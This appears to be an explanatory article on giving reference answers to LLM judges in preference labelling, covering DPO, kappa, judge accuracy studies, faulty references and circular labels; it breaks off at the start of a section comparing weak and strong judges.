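# Reference answers in AI preference labelling: when they make labels reliable and when they make them circular

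## What does it mean to give a judge model a reference answer?

A judge model is a language model that scores an answer to a prompt or chooses the better of two answers. Developers use judge models to compare chatbots and to produce labels for training other language models. A reference answer is an answer to the same prompt that the developers consider good or correct. They include it in the judge's input alongside the answers being judged. This is called reference-guided labelling. In reference-free labelling, the judge has only the prompt, the answers being judged and its parametric knowledge, meaning whatever its training stored in its weights.

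### How a model learns from labels

Pre-training on large amounts of text gives a language model broad knowledge but does little to make it follow instructions. Developers usually train it to do that in two stages. In the first, called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model to reproduce given answers to given prompts, which makes those answers more probable. In the second, they train it on preference pairs. To create a pair, the model writes two answers to one prompt and a labeller marks which is better. One reason for the second stage is that people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer themselves.

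Older methods first fit a separate reward model to the preference pairs and then trained the language model to earn high rewards from it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

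Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer labelled better and $y_l$ is the answer labelled worse. The model in training gives an answer $y$ probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and a frozen copy from before this stage gives it probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs.

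The loss is lower when the model has raised the probability of the better-labelled answer by a larger factor since the start of training than that of the worse-labelled one. At the start, both fractions equal 1 and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If the model doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the loss at $\beta=0.1$ falls to about 0.626.

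The label enters the formula only by deciding which answer is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$, so a label based on a slip pushes the model as hard as one based on a factual check. Rafailov and colleagues show from the gradient that DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model currently orders against their labels. If the model learns during training to rank a mislabelled pair correctly, that pair then pushes it harder in the wrong direction.

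### Why a model does the labelling

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and preference training needs many of them. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers to each of 60,000 prompts and compared every pair, which makes ten comparisons per prompt and 600,000 in all.

The case for giving this work to a model goes back largely to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023). They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers to 80 two-turn questions, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 judge the same answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed 81% of the time. These figures drop to 66% and 63% if the count includes ties and verdicts that flipped when the two answers swapped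 places.

Raw percentages like these flatter a judge, because two raters who label at random also agree on many items. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 at full agreement. Suppose GPT-4 and the human voters each picked either side half the time. Then $P_e$ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.70. By the same calculation, 81% agreement between two human voters gives a kappa of 0.62.

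When raters give most answers the same label, chance alone can explain almost all of their agreement. Suppose two raters grade 100 answers, each marks 90 of them correct, and they agree on 84. The agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, even though the raw agreement is nearly the same as before.

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, preferred kappa to correlation for a related reason. A judge that always scores a little too harshly can correlate almost perfectly with human graders and still disagree with them on most scores. Their human graders reached an average kappa of 0.80 when they compared 1,994 answers with ground-truth answers. But kappa measures agreement rather than truth, so two graders who copy from the same faulty answer key will score a perfect 1.

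Judge models have improved since 2023, but they still make many mistakes. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 score four answers to each prompt, once each, with its reasoning mode off and no reference answer. It gave the correct answer the highest score in about 72% of cases, with ties counted as failures. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists sensitivity to prompt wording and answer order among judges' systematic errors, and criticizes most pipelines for either treating the judge's output as ground truth or correcting it with rules of thumb. Giving the judge a reference answer is one way to improve its output.

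### One prompt, one reference, two answers

Zheng and colleagues show why a judge might need help even on easy material, using an arithmetic question that GPT-4 could answer until wrong answers in its prompt misled it. Benjamin buys five copies of a science-fiction novel at $20 each, three copies of a history book at $30 and two copies of a philosophy book at $45, for a total of $280. GPT-4 got this total when it had only the question to answer. When it was asked to judge two answers, $115 and $295, without a reference, it worked out the three products correctly but added 100, 90 and 90 to make 295, and declared the second answer right.

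Suppose the model that will learn from the labels gives two different answers to Benjamin's question, and the judge has a reference answer to compare them with.

| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Reference | The novels cost 5 × $20 = $100, the history books 3 × $30 = $90 and the philosophy books 2 × $45 = $90. The total is $280. |
| Answer A | $280. He spends $90 on history, the same again on philosophy, and $100 on the novels. |
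| Answer B | The novels cost 5 × $20 = $100, the history books 3 × $30 = $90 and the philosophy books 2 × $45 = $90. The total is $295. |

Answer A is correct but shares little of the reference's wording. Answer B repeats the reference almost word for word but gets the total wrong, making the same mistake GPT-4 made as a judge. Which answer the judge prefers depends on how it uses the reference.

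### Three forms of reference-guided labelling

A judge can use the reference as an answer key, comparing it with the final result in the candidate answer. *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis* (2026) includes such a prompt for finance questions. The judge extracts the figure from the candidate answer, converts it and the reference to common units, and returns a score between 0 and 1 without using outside knowledge. On Benjamin's question, Answer A gets full marks, and Answer B gets no credit for the shared wording.

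Longer answers may include material that is not in the reference answer, so the judge needs a rule for handling it. The prompt in *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark on American company filings, allows the judge to penalise only direct contradictions of the reference answer. The reasoning is that a judge given the reference answer but not the full filings cannot check whether the filings support an extra claim.

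**A judge can grade one answer at a time beside a reference.** In Zheng and colleagues' version, the judge first compares the answer with the reference, corrects any mistakes and then picks a number from 1 to 10. *GPBam* (2026) uses the same form for German public-law exams, where the judge acts as the examiner and rates how well an essay agrees with the model solution in accuracy, completeness and legal argument. Han and colleagues used a metric in which the judge scores each answer twice, with the order of the answer and the reference swapped the second time. The judge gives a 0, 2 or 4 each time, and the metric divides both scores by four and averages them, so a 4 and a 2 give 0.75. To get a preference pair from such scores, developers grade several answers to one prompt and pair a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one.

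A judge model can compare two answers with a reference in view. It receives the prompt, the reference and both candidates, and names the better one or, in some versions, declares a tie. Its choice gives a preference pair directly. Judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first, so careful users ask twice, with the order reversed the second time. When Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 without a reference on pairs of very similar answers, it gave the same verdict after the swap in only 65% of cases. They therefore counted a win only when the judge preferred the same answer in both orders.

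Pairwise prompts differ in how much authority they give the reference. *Inject or Navigate?* (2026), on questions about legal documents, has the judge treat a verified reference as authoritative ground truth and pick the answer that reflects it more accurately. Shi and colleagues wrote two prompts. With RefEval, the judge decides which answer follows the instruction better, using the reference to check facts and as an example of a successful reply. With RefMatch, it decides which answer is more similar to the reference. The RefMatch prompt includes a warning that overlapping words don't count as a match if an answer fails the instruction, so a competent judge should still reject Answer B. But a weaker judge that takes "similar" literally could easily choose it.

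Both of these prompts also discourage material that goes beyond the reference. *Fin-RATE* does nearly the opposite, treating the reference as a minimum and not penalizing extra correct detail. An answer with one more true and useful sentence than the reference can pass under *Fin-RATE* and lose under either of these prompts, so the term "reference-guided" is not very informative without the instructions.

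### Who writes the reference

A gold reference is one that people have written or checked. Shi and colleagues made a small set by having an expert revise GPT-4o's references for 23 prompts on which GPT-4o had judged wrongly while using them. The expert saw the instructions but not the candidate answers or the human verdict on them, so the revisions could not favour either candidate.

A synthetic reference is one that a language model writes and nobody checks. Synthetic references are attractive because they are cheap. Shi and colleagues paid about $40 for 60,000 of them from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model than the small ones they wanted to train.

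A self-generated reference is a synthetic reference written by the judge itself. It gives the judge no new knowledge, but Benjamin's sum shows why it can still help. Zheng and colleagues first had GPT-4 solve each problem without seeing the candidates, then put its solution in the judging prompt as the reference, and the judge accepted far fewer wrong answers. It improved because it solved each problem before the candidates could influence its solution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends references above all for factual tasks on which the judge may lack reliable knowledge. A self-generated reference helps much less with these tasks, because a judge that gets a date wrong will write the wrong date in the reference and then grade by it.

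### Other things called a reference

In all these cases the reference is an anchor for content, meaning that the judge uses it as a fixed guide to what a good answer to the prompt contains. The literature also uses "reference" and "anchor" for other things, which are easy to confuse with this use.

Lail and Markham add what they call a reference example to the judge's prompt. This is an answer to a different question, together with the score it received. The example fixes the judge's scale, so that a 7 means roughly the same from one question to the next, but it contains no information about the right answer to the current question. Consistent with this, an example from an unrelated category (such as safety, for a mathematics question) raised the judge's accuracy as much as one from the same category did.

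The judge is meant to trust a reference answer, but a baseline answer is only there for comparison and may be bad. To rank many chatbots, evaluators often compare each one's answers with the baseline answers of one fixed model. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a test whose prompt contains both a baseline and a reference. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, supplied the baseline for all 350 questions, and each chatbot's score depended on how often it beat that baseline. GPT-4-Turbo, which also acted as the judge, wrote the reference after reading three assistants' answers.

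The subscript in $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is also confusing. It refers to DPO's "reference model" or "reference policy", which is a frozen copy of the model being trained and is unrelated to a reference answer.

### The pipeline that uses a reference twice

Reference answers rarely exist for the judge's benefit alone. Someone who has 60,000 good answers to 60,000 prompts also has an excellent set for instruction tuning, and it would seem wasteful not to use it. The pipeline of Shi and colleagues does both:

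1. DeepSeek-V3 writes one reference answer to each prompt.
2. The developers tune a small model, such as Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on those references.
3. The tuned model writes five new answers to each of the same prompts.
4. A judge with the same references in view compares the five answers, and the best and the worst become a preference pair.
5. DPO trains the model on those pairs.

The judge in the fourth step is the tuned model itself, so the same text has been a training target for both the answering model and the judge, as well as the standard for the verdict. This is a reused reference, meaning one shown to the judge after the trained model, the judge or both were tuned on it. Shi and colleagues chose this design because good answers may be available where preference labels are scarce or costly. Their models did better on two chatbot benchmarks than models trained with a reference-free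 judge, so labels made with reused references can still be useful.

Labels are harder to interpret when the model being judged was tuned on the reference answers. Suppose the tuning data included the reference answer about Benjamin's books, and the tuned model now gives the same three products in the same order and a total of $280. The judge finds a near-perfect match and gives the same label whether the model did the sum or reproduced its training text. The label is circular if earlier training alone could produce the match and someone still offers the match as evidence of quality.

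Anyone relying on a reference-guided label therefore has to ask whether the reference is a good standard for the task and whether it is independent of what it is used to judge. A single reference is plainly a good standard for Benjamin's total, but for a poem or a piece of advice it may be one of hundreds of good replies. A mediocre synthetic reference can be independent, and even a flawless gold one may not be if the trained model has already learned it.

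## How much do references improve the labels?

A judge with a correct reference doesn't have to solve the problem itself. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues measured how much this helps, using ten mathematics questions from their MT-Bench question set. They showed GPT-4 the answers of two small chatbots in both orders and counted how often it accepted a wrong answer as right. With the ordinary judging prompt, it did so in 14 of 20 trials. When told to solve the problem before judging, it did so in 6, although it still often repeated a chatbot's mistake in its own working. When given a reference that it had written without seeing the chatbots' answers, it did so in only 3.

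Twenty trials give only a rough estimate of the effect's size. Most later experiments use references from a stronger model or from people, and these references can also add knowledge that the judge lacks.

### From solving to comparing

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, put the difficulty of judging without a reference into a formula. Suppose a question has $k$ possible answers and the judge would solve it correctly with probability $c$. The judge approves a candidate answer when it matches the judge's own solution. It therefore approves a correct answer with probability $c$. It approves a wrong one only if it has made the same mistake itself. If its mistakes spread evenly over the wrong options, that happens with probability $(1-c)/(k-1)$. The chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, with ties counted as half, is then

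$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+c-\frac{1-c}{k-1}\right)$$

By the formula, a judge that solves 60% of four-option questions gets an AUC of 0.73, and one that solves 25% gets 0.5, which is no better than chance. These values are upper limits, because a judge and a candidate with similar training tend to make the same mistakes.

Chen and colleagues tested the limit with Claude Sonnet as the judge. On five-option research mathematics questions, it solved 27%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing, and its AUC was 0.49. On factual questions, it solved 57% and its AUC was 0.74, just under the limit of 0.78. One of their five measurements exceeded the limit. Claude Haiku scored 0.79 on graduate science questions, where the limit was 0.69. They suspect this figure is too high because, on that dataset, they could not separate recognising correct answers from recognising easy questions. Judges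 can also exceed the limit on tasks where an answer is easier to check than to find. For example, a judge can reject a physics result with the wrong units without solving the problem.

A reference replaces the judge's own solution, so $c$ becomes the probability that the reference is right, and the judge's remaining errors come from comparing texts. This suggests that the gain should depend on how much more the reference's writer knows about the problem than the judge does, and that a judge must be good enough at comparing texts to benefit at all.

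### Questions with one right answer

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports results that fit both predictions. It pairs each of 1,000 reasoning questions and their reference answers with one correct and one incorrect response, both checked by at least two people. The judge sees one response at a time and labels it correct or incorrect, so guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | With reference (%) | Without reference (%) |
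|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8 | 78.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.2 | 44.5 |

Eleven of the twelve judges tested scored 5.6 to 19.0 points lower without the reference. The exception was the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, which scored below 50% with or without a reference and evidently could not use one. Size alone doesn't predict how much a reference helps, since Qwen3-1.7B is nearly as small and gained the most.

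Even good judges make mistakes when comparing a response with the reference. Common mistakes were rejecting a correct list because its values were in a different order, and rejecting an algebraic expression because it was not simplified. Yan and colleagues also built a harder set from 1,000 responses on which five strong judges had split three to two. GPT-4o judged 72.6% of these correctly when shown the reference, and the best judges 87.9%.

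Label accuracy matters for training. Yan and colleagues trained a small model by reinforcement learning, using different judges to supply the rewards. More accurate judges produced larger improvements, and the weakest could make the model worse.

Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, tested judges on answers closer to ordinary chatbot output, with several sentences to mark against a short reference. Three judge models and three graduate students marked answers to 100 questions from each of three datasets as true or false. On trivia questions, kappa between a judge and the majority of the students reached 0.93. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the judges agreed less with the students and tended to be stricter. By majority vote, the judges passed 48% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers, and the students passed 55%. Combining the three judges' verdicts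 usually brought them closer to the students. This agreement shows that a judge can apply an answer key much as a person does, but not how much the key improved the labels, because the students had the same references.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) points out another reason why high scores are easy to get on this kind of material. A correct answer largely repeats the reference, so a judge has little reason to reject it.

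### Instructions with many good answers

Most prompts in preference training have no answer key. Shi and colleagues ran the most thorough test of references on prompts of this wider kind. They used 11 open models as judges, from Mistral-7B to Qwen-2.5-72B, on 1,385 pairs of answers for which people had marked the better one. The pairs came from five datasets:

- LLMBar-Natural, with ordinary instructions
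- LLMBar-Adversarial, where the worse answer is polished but misses the instruction
- MT-Bench
- InstruSum, where the instruction asks for a particular kind of summary
- HREF, which covers tasks such as classification, extraction and rewriting

GPT-4o wrote the references. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and its accuracy is the average share of verdicts that matched the human choice.

| Judging prompt | Writer of the reference | Average accuracy (%) |
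|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | none | 72.3 |
| Basic prompt, reasoning before the verdict | none | 71.2 |
| Shi and colleagues' reference-free prompt | none | 73.7 |
| Reference with little guidance | the judge itself | 73.3 |
| Reference with little guidance | GPT-4o | 74.0 |
| RefMatch | GPT-4o | 77.7 |
| RefEval | GPT-4o | 79.1 |

Adding a reference on its own improves accuracy very little. Replacing the judge's own reference with GPT-4o's, in the same prompt, raised accuracy by only 0.7 points. Relative to the basic prompt, better instructions alone added 1.4 points, and a GPT-4o reference with little guidance added 1.7. RefEval, which combines the two, added 6.8 points, more than twice the sum of the separate gains. The prompts also differ in other wording, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate these changes, but it suggests that the judges needed instructions on what the reference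 was for.

RefEval keeps the criteria of the reference-free prompt and adds instructions to check facts against the reference and treat it as an example of a good reply. RefMatch drops the separate fact check and bases the verdict on similarity to the reference.

The open judges scored 1.4 points lower on average with RefMatch than with RefEval. The gap was larger for GPT-4o, which was right 86.8% of the time with no reference, 87.6% with RefEval and 84.6% with RefMatch. A strong judge apparently does worse when it has to match answers to a reference instead of using its own judgement. Small changes in wording also had large effects. The open judges were right only 75.2% of the time with a version of RefEval that put the reference into a list of general grading rules.

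The gains also varied by dataset. Compared with the reference-free prompt, RefEval gained about 7 points on HREF and LLMBar-Adversarial, where a reference makes a polished but irrelevant answer easier to spot. It gained about 3.5 points on LLMBar-Natural and InstruSum. It gained 5.8 points on MT-Bench, but partly because the reference-free prompt did worse there than the basic one (70.9% against 74.6%). The reference-free prompt may have done worse because it penalises unrequested explanations, which people often like in a chat. The HREF developers' own reference-free prompt reached 76.5% on MT-Bench, almost the same as RefEval's 76.7%.

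### Which judges gain

Shi and colleagues emphasise that weaker judges benefit most. They cite Llama-3-8B, which rises from 60.1% with the basic prompt to 77.5% with RefEval. Llama-3.1-70B rises only from 85.2% to 85.9%.

| Judge | Basic prompt (%) | Reference-free prompt (%) | RefEval (%) | Gain over reference-free prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 79.4 | 83.4 | 84.6 | +1.2 |
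| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 82.3 | 80.1 | 84.9 | +4.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 81.5 | 83.3 | 82.4 | −0.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 65.6 | 63.7 | 73.2 | +9.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.8 | 80.8 | 85.7 | +4.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 71.8 | 77.3 | 79.5 | +2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0 | 71.8 | 79.4 | +7.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 73.5 | 74.5 | 77.4 | +2.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.1 | 72.3 | 77.5 | +5.2 |
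| Mistral-7B | 47.0 | 61.2 | 69.6 | +8.4 |

The last column is the fairer measure of the reference's effect. Llama-3-8B gained 17.4 points in total, but a better prompt produced 12.2 of those points without any reference. The remaining 5.2 points are still worth having. On this measure too, the judges that were weakest without a reference mostly gained the most, and the strongest gained little.

Qwen-2.5-14B did slightly worse with the reference, scoring 82.4% with RefEval and 83.3% with the reference-free prompt. This contradicts the claim in the paper's appendix that the improvement over the reference-free baselines is statistically significant for every model. The appendix table marks the higher score as significantly worse, which must be a mistake. The table also shows no significant difference between the two prompts for Llama-3.1-70B, so the claim fails for at least two of the eleven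 judges.

The paper's averages also disagree, though this is a smaller problem. The per-judge figures average 75.8% without a reference and 80.0% with RefEval, a gain of 4.2 points, while the overall table gives 73.7% and 79.1%, a gain of 5.4. Both are meant to cover the same judges and datasets, so one can probably conclude only that the gain is between four and five and a half points.

GPT-4o's help added little for the two largest judges, Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B. When they wrote their own grading criteria and reference before judging, their accuracy averaged 83.6%, against 84.0% with RefEval. On MT-Bench, RefEval lowered their accuracy from 81.1% to 79.5%.

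References help in pointwise scoring too. Shi and colleagues had the judges rate each answer separately from 1 to 5 and took the higher score as the preference. With a reference, the open judges' accuracy rose from 67.8% to 73.6%, and the average for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 rose from 80.0% to 81.7%. Both groups were still less accurate than in direct comparisons. The baseline used the basic prompt, so better instructions may again explain some of the gain.

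### How good the reference must be

GPT-4o gained 0.8 points over the reference-free prompt when it used references it had written. Shi and colleagues tested whether better references would help strong judges more, using the 23 references that an expert had revised, all for prompts in LLMBar-Adversarial. GPT-4o's accuracy on that dataset rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, and GPT-4.1, Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B each gained 1.8 to 1.9 points.

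This is weak evidence for the paper's claim that human-quality references improve frontier judges. GPT-4o had got all 23 prompts wrong, so its score on them could hardly fall, and new references of no better quality might also have reversed a few verdicts. GPT-4o's gain was only about five of the dataset's 319 pairs. The other three judges' gains are more convincing, because their errors did not determine which references the expert revised.

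Using weaker reference writers tests more clearly whether the writer must know more than the judge. In Appendix C.1, Shi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with two smaller models, Mistral-Nemo and Tulu-2-7B. The figures are averages over four datasets, excluding HREF.

| Writer of the reference | Llama-3.1-70B as judge (%) | Qwen-2.5-7B as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.6 | 73.5 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 85.0 | 72.6 |
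| Tulu-2-7B | 83.4 | 73.1 |
| None | 83.2 | 71.0 |

References from a 7B model raised the 70B judge's score by only 0.2 points, to 83.4%. Elsewhere in the appendix, the paper suggests a gain of three points, but it mixes different data by comparing that 83.4% with 80.3%, the judge's reference-free score on LLMBar-Adversarial alone. The small judge gained more, about two points, with references from either of the weaker writers.

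Several references help slightly more than one, at least when the judge uses them separately. In one test, the judges compared each pair once per reference, using references from different frontier models, and the majority verdict decided. Accuracy rose from 81.4% with one reference to 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. (The main experiment gave only 79.1%, so the differences are more informative than the levels.) Putting three references into a single prompt worked worse than using one. Across four datasets, accuracy was 76.2% when the judge considered overall similarity and 74.8% when it looked for the best match to any of the three, against 78.2% for RefEval with one reference.

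### Does agreement between judges mean better labels?

References also made the judges agree with one another more. Shi and colleagues found that average agreement across all pairs of open judges rose from 76.6% with the reference-free prompt to 81.4% with RefEval. They take this as a sign that the reference gives the judges a shared basis for judging. But agreement could also rise because reading the same reference leads the judges to make the same new mistakes.

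The published figures are enough to tell these explanations apart. When two judges disagree on a two-way choice, exactly one of them is right. If $A$ is their rate of agreement and $p$ is their average accuracy, the share of cases in which both are wrong is therefore

$$W=\frac{1+A}{2}-p$$

The rate of shared mistakes fell from 14.6% without a reference (0.883 − 0.737) to 11.6% with RefEval (0.907 − 0.791), so the additional agreement was on correct verdicts. When one judge was wrong, the other was wrong too about 55% of the time in both conditions, so the remaining mistakes were no more likely to be shared.

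MT-Bench is a partial exception. Shared mistakes also became slightly rarer there, but the chance that a second judge repeated the first one's mistake rose from about 58% to 62%. All of this assumes that the paper calculated accuracy and agreement from the same verdicts. The references were also mostly good. If many had been wrong, higher agreement would mean much less, because the judges could all have repeated the same error.

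### What happens with current judges

Most of the judges in these experiments date from 2024, and models have improved a lot since. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 newer decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of options without writing reasoning. On JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, these models scored between 66.6% and 84.6% without a reference.

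Subramanian then had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 write one short reference per prompt, with reasoning switched on, and asked the decision models whether each answer's final result matched the reference. All 14 models improved, and 11 of them scored between 90.3% and 93.4%. GPT-5.6 scored 93.1% when it judged the pairs itself with reasoning. These results are close to what the argument about $c$ predicts, because once a judge relies on the reference, its accuracy depends mainly on the model that wrote the reference.

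Giving a decision model a reference is also much cheaper than using a reasoning model when each prompt has many answers. Picking the best of 16 answers with one reference and 16 calls to Jev, one of the decision models, cost about half a cent per prompt. GPT-5.6 with reasoning was about as accurate but cost more than eight cents.

The method worked less well on RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four answers and many prompts have no single final result to match. The four decision models that did best without a reference lost between 1 and 8 points when they used one, while the other ten gained, some only slightly. For 11 of the 14, a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each answer worked better than the reference. Subramanian did not give references to the frontier judges in the comparison, so these results don't show whether references would have helped them.

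*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) compared giving the judge a reference with letting it reason for longer, on the narrower task of checking the values that an AI agent passes to software tools. Of the four combinations of reference and reasoning, a reference with reasoning switched off worked best. The benefit depended on what the reference's writer could see. In one setting, the judge saw only a shortened history of the agent's work, and limiting the writer to that same history caused the largest loss.

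References do not always help weak judges. *VisionQ* (2026) had judges compare images produced by computer-vision methods, such as 3D reconstructions, and added a reference image for 205 questions. GPT-5.3-codex and two larger models from Google's Gemma 4 family improved by 8 to 10 points, but the small Gemma-4-E4B got about 9 points worse. It may have struggled to use an extra image, much as Llama-3.2-1B struggled to use a written answer key.

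Strong judges can still gain a lot from a reference that contains something they could not work out. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) asked six question-answering systems 755 questions about research on perovskite solar cells, such as what the median efficiency of a group of devices was. They computed the correct answers from a database of 45,441 device records and had judges mark the systems' 4,530 answers.

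| Judge | Kappa with answer key | Kappa with retrieved material | Kappa with question and answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.982 | 0.576 | 0.557 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.673 | 0.226 | 0.087 |

Without the key, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the correct marking on 84.9% of answers. A judge that rejected every answer would have agreed on 79.6%, because only 20.4% of the answers were correct. Qwen3-14B accepted almost half of the wrong answers and gave first place to the system that answered from memory, which was the worst of the six and right only 4.2% of the time.

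The retrieved material consisted of up to eight passages from the literature and, for the one system that queried the database, its queries and their results. This material barely helped Claude Opus 5.5, since eight passages are too few to establish a median over hundreds of devices. Only the answer key came with a rule on how much numerical error to allow, so some of the improvement may be due to that rule rather than to the answers themselves.

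## What happens when the reference is wrong, or the judge disbelieves it?

In the experiments so far, the references were mostly right and the judges mostly used them. When a reference is wrong, a judge may follow it and reward an answer that repeats its mistake. A judge may also reject a reference, right or wrong, because it conflicts with the judge's parametric knowledge. Always following the reference avoids the second problem but leaves the judge fully exposed to the first, and relying only on its own knowledge does the opposite.

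### How common faulty references are

MT-Bench's standard pipeline shows the judge references that GPT-4 wrote for the mathematics and reasoning questions. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked these 40 references and found 15 incorrect or inconsistent. They call a reference inconsistent if its final answer is right but its reasoning is wrong. A reference for Benjamin's books would be inconsistent if it gave $90 for the novels and $100 for the philosophy books and still reached $280. Such an error does little harm if the judge compares only final results, but a judge that also compares the working may mark down a sound answer.

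After correcting the 40 references, Krumdick and colleagues added 160 questions on business and finance, arranged as 80 two-turn conversations. Financial professionals wrote the questions and references from scratch, and each pair took about an hour to write, clean up and verify.

A wrong reference answer to an accounting question can be hard to spot. In one question, Abigail leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 up front and $9,000 at the end of each year. The question asks how the lease affects her accounts to 31 December. The reference spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the lease, so the expense is $10,500 a year, or $7,875 for the nine months. Since she has paid only $3,000 so far, she must also record $4,875 as owed. A reference that recorded the $3,000 payment as the expense would be wrong, but it would look reasonable to anyone who didn't know the accounting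 rule.

### What a judge can do with its own reference

Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct, incorrect or unsure. They were told to mark a response as incorrect if any part of it was wrong. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% of responses without a clear verdict. That left 1,036 responses for a judge to mark one at a time and 604 pairs with one correct and one incorrect response.

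Five of the six models then judged responses with no reference, with their own answer to the question as the reference, or with the human reference. The prompts with a reference stated that the reference was always correct. In the pairwise test, a verdict that changed with the order of the two responses counted as a tie.

People had also marked the judges' own answers, so Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions a judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. GPT-4o's kappa with the human markers in the pairwise test, shown in the table, differs greatly between the two groups.

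| Questions | No reference | Its own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

GPT-4o's own reference answers raised its kappa as a judge only on questions it could already answer. That gain was enough to bring overall kappa almost halfway from its level with no reference to its level with a human one. On the questions GPT-4o could not answer, the human reference raised kappa to nearly the level it reached on the others.

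GPT-4o's fall from 0.28 to 0.14 with its own reference on questions it couldn't answer could be noise, since the 95% intervals are ±0.15 and ±0.17. But the other four judges' scores also fell: Llama-3.3-70B from 0.27 to 0.19, Phi-4 from 0.22 to 0.13, Qwen-2.5-7B from 0.16 to 0.09 and Yi-1.5-34B from 0.10 to 0.08. The five results are not independent, because the judges worked on overlapping questions and responses. They support the conclusion that a self-generated reference doesn't help on questions the judge can't answer, and may do slight harm. A 2026 revision of the paper supports the same conclusion with slightly different figures for GPT-4o with its own reference, 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on the others.

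The study favours the human reference because the markers saw the same human references as the judges and were told to grade as if those references were correct, even if they noticed an error. Part of the 0.85 may therefore come from the shared answer key, and the study can't detect mistakes in that key.

### Why a self-generated reference adds no new information

Let $Q$ be the question, $K$ the judge's parametric knowledge, $T$ the correct answer and $R$ the reference. A judge that writes its own reference uses only $Q$ and $K$, plus some randomness in choosing words. Once $Q$ and $K$ are fixed, $R$ therefore contains no further information about $T$:

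$$I(T;R\mid Q,K)=0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $T$. It can be above zero for a human-written reference, because the writer may know things the judge does not.

Writing its own reference helps a judge because it doesn't make perfect use of its knowledge, and candidate answers can mislead it even on questions it can solve. Without a reference, GPT-4o reached a kappa of only 0.51 on questions it had answered correctly. Its own reference brought it most of the way to its score with a human reference.

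But a self-generated reference can't supply knowledge the judge lacks. In this experiment, the reference was the judge's own earlier answer, so it was wrong on every question the judge had answered wrongly. Without human markers, a pipeline has no record of which questions those are.

Single grading, where the judge marks one response at a time, is a partial exception. On questions that Qwen-2.5-7B had got wrong, its own references raised its kappa from 0.13 to 0.29. This is likely because a wrong reference makes a judge stricter. When a question is too hard for the judge, many of the responses to it are probably wrong too, and a stricter judge will reject more of them. Strictness doesn't help in a pairwise comparison, where the judge has to pick the one right answer out of two.

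### Can a weak judge with good references beat a strong one?

Krumdick and colleagues argue that a small model with human references can judge better than a larger one such as GPT-4o. Their results support this in some comparisons and contradict it in others.

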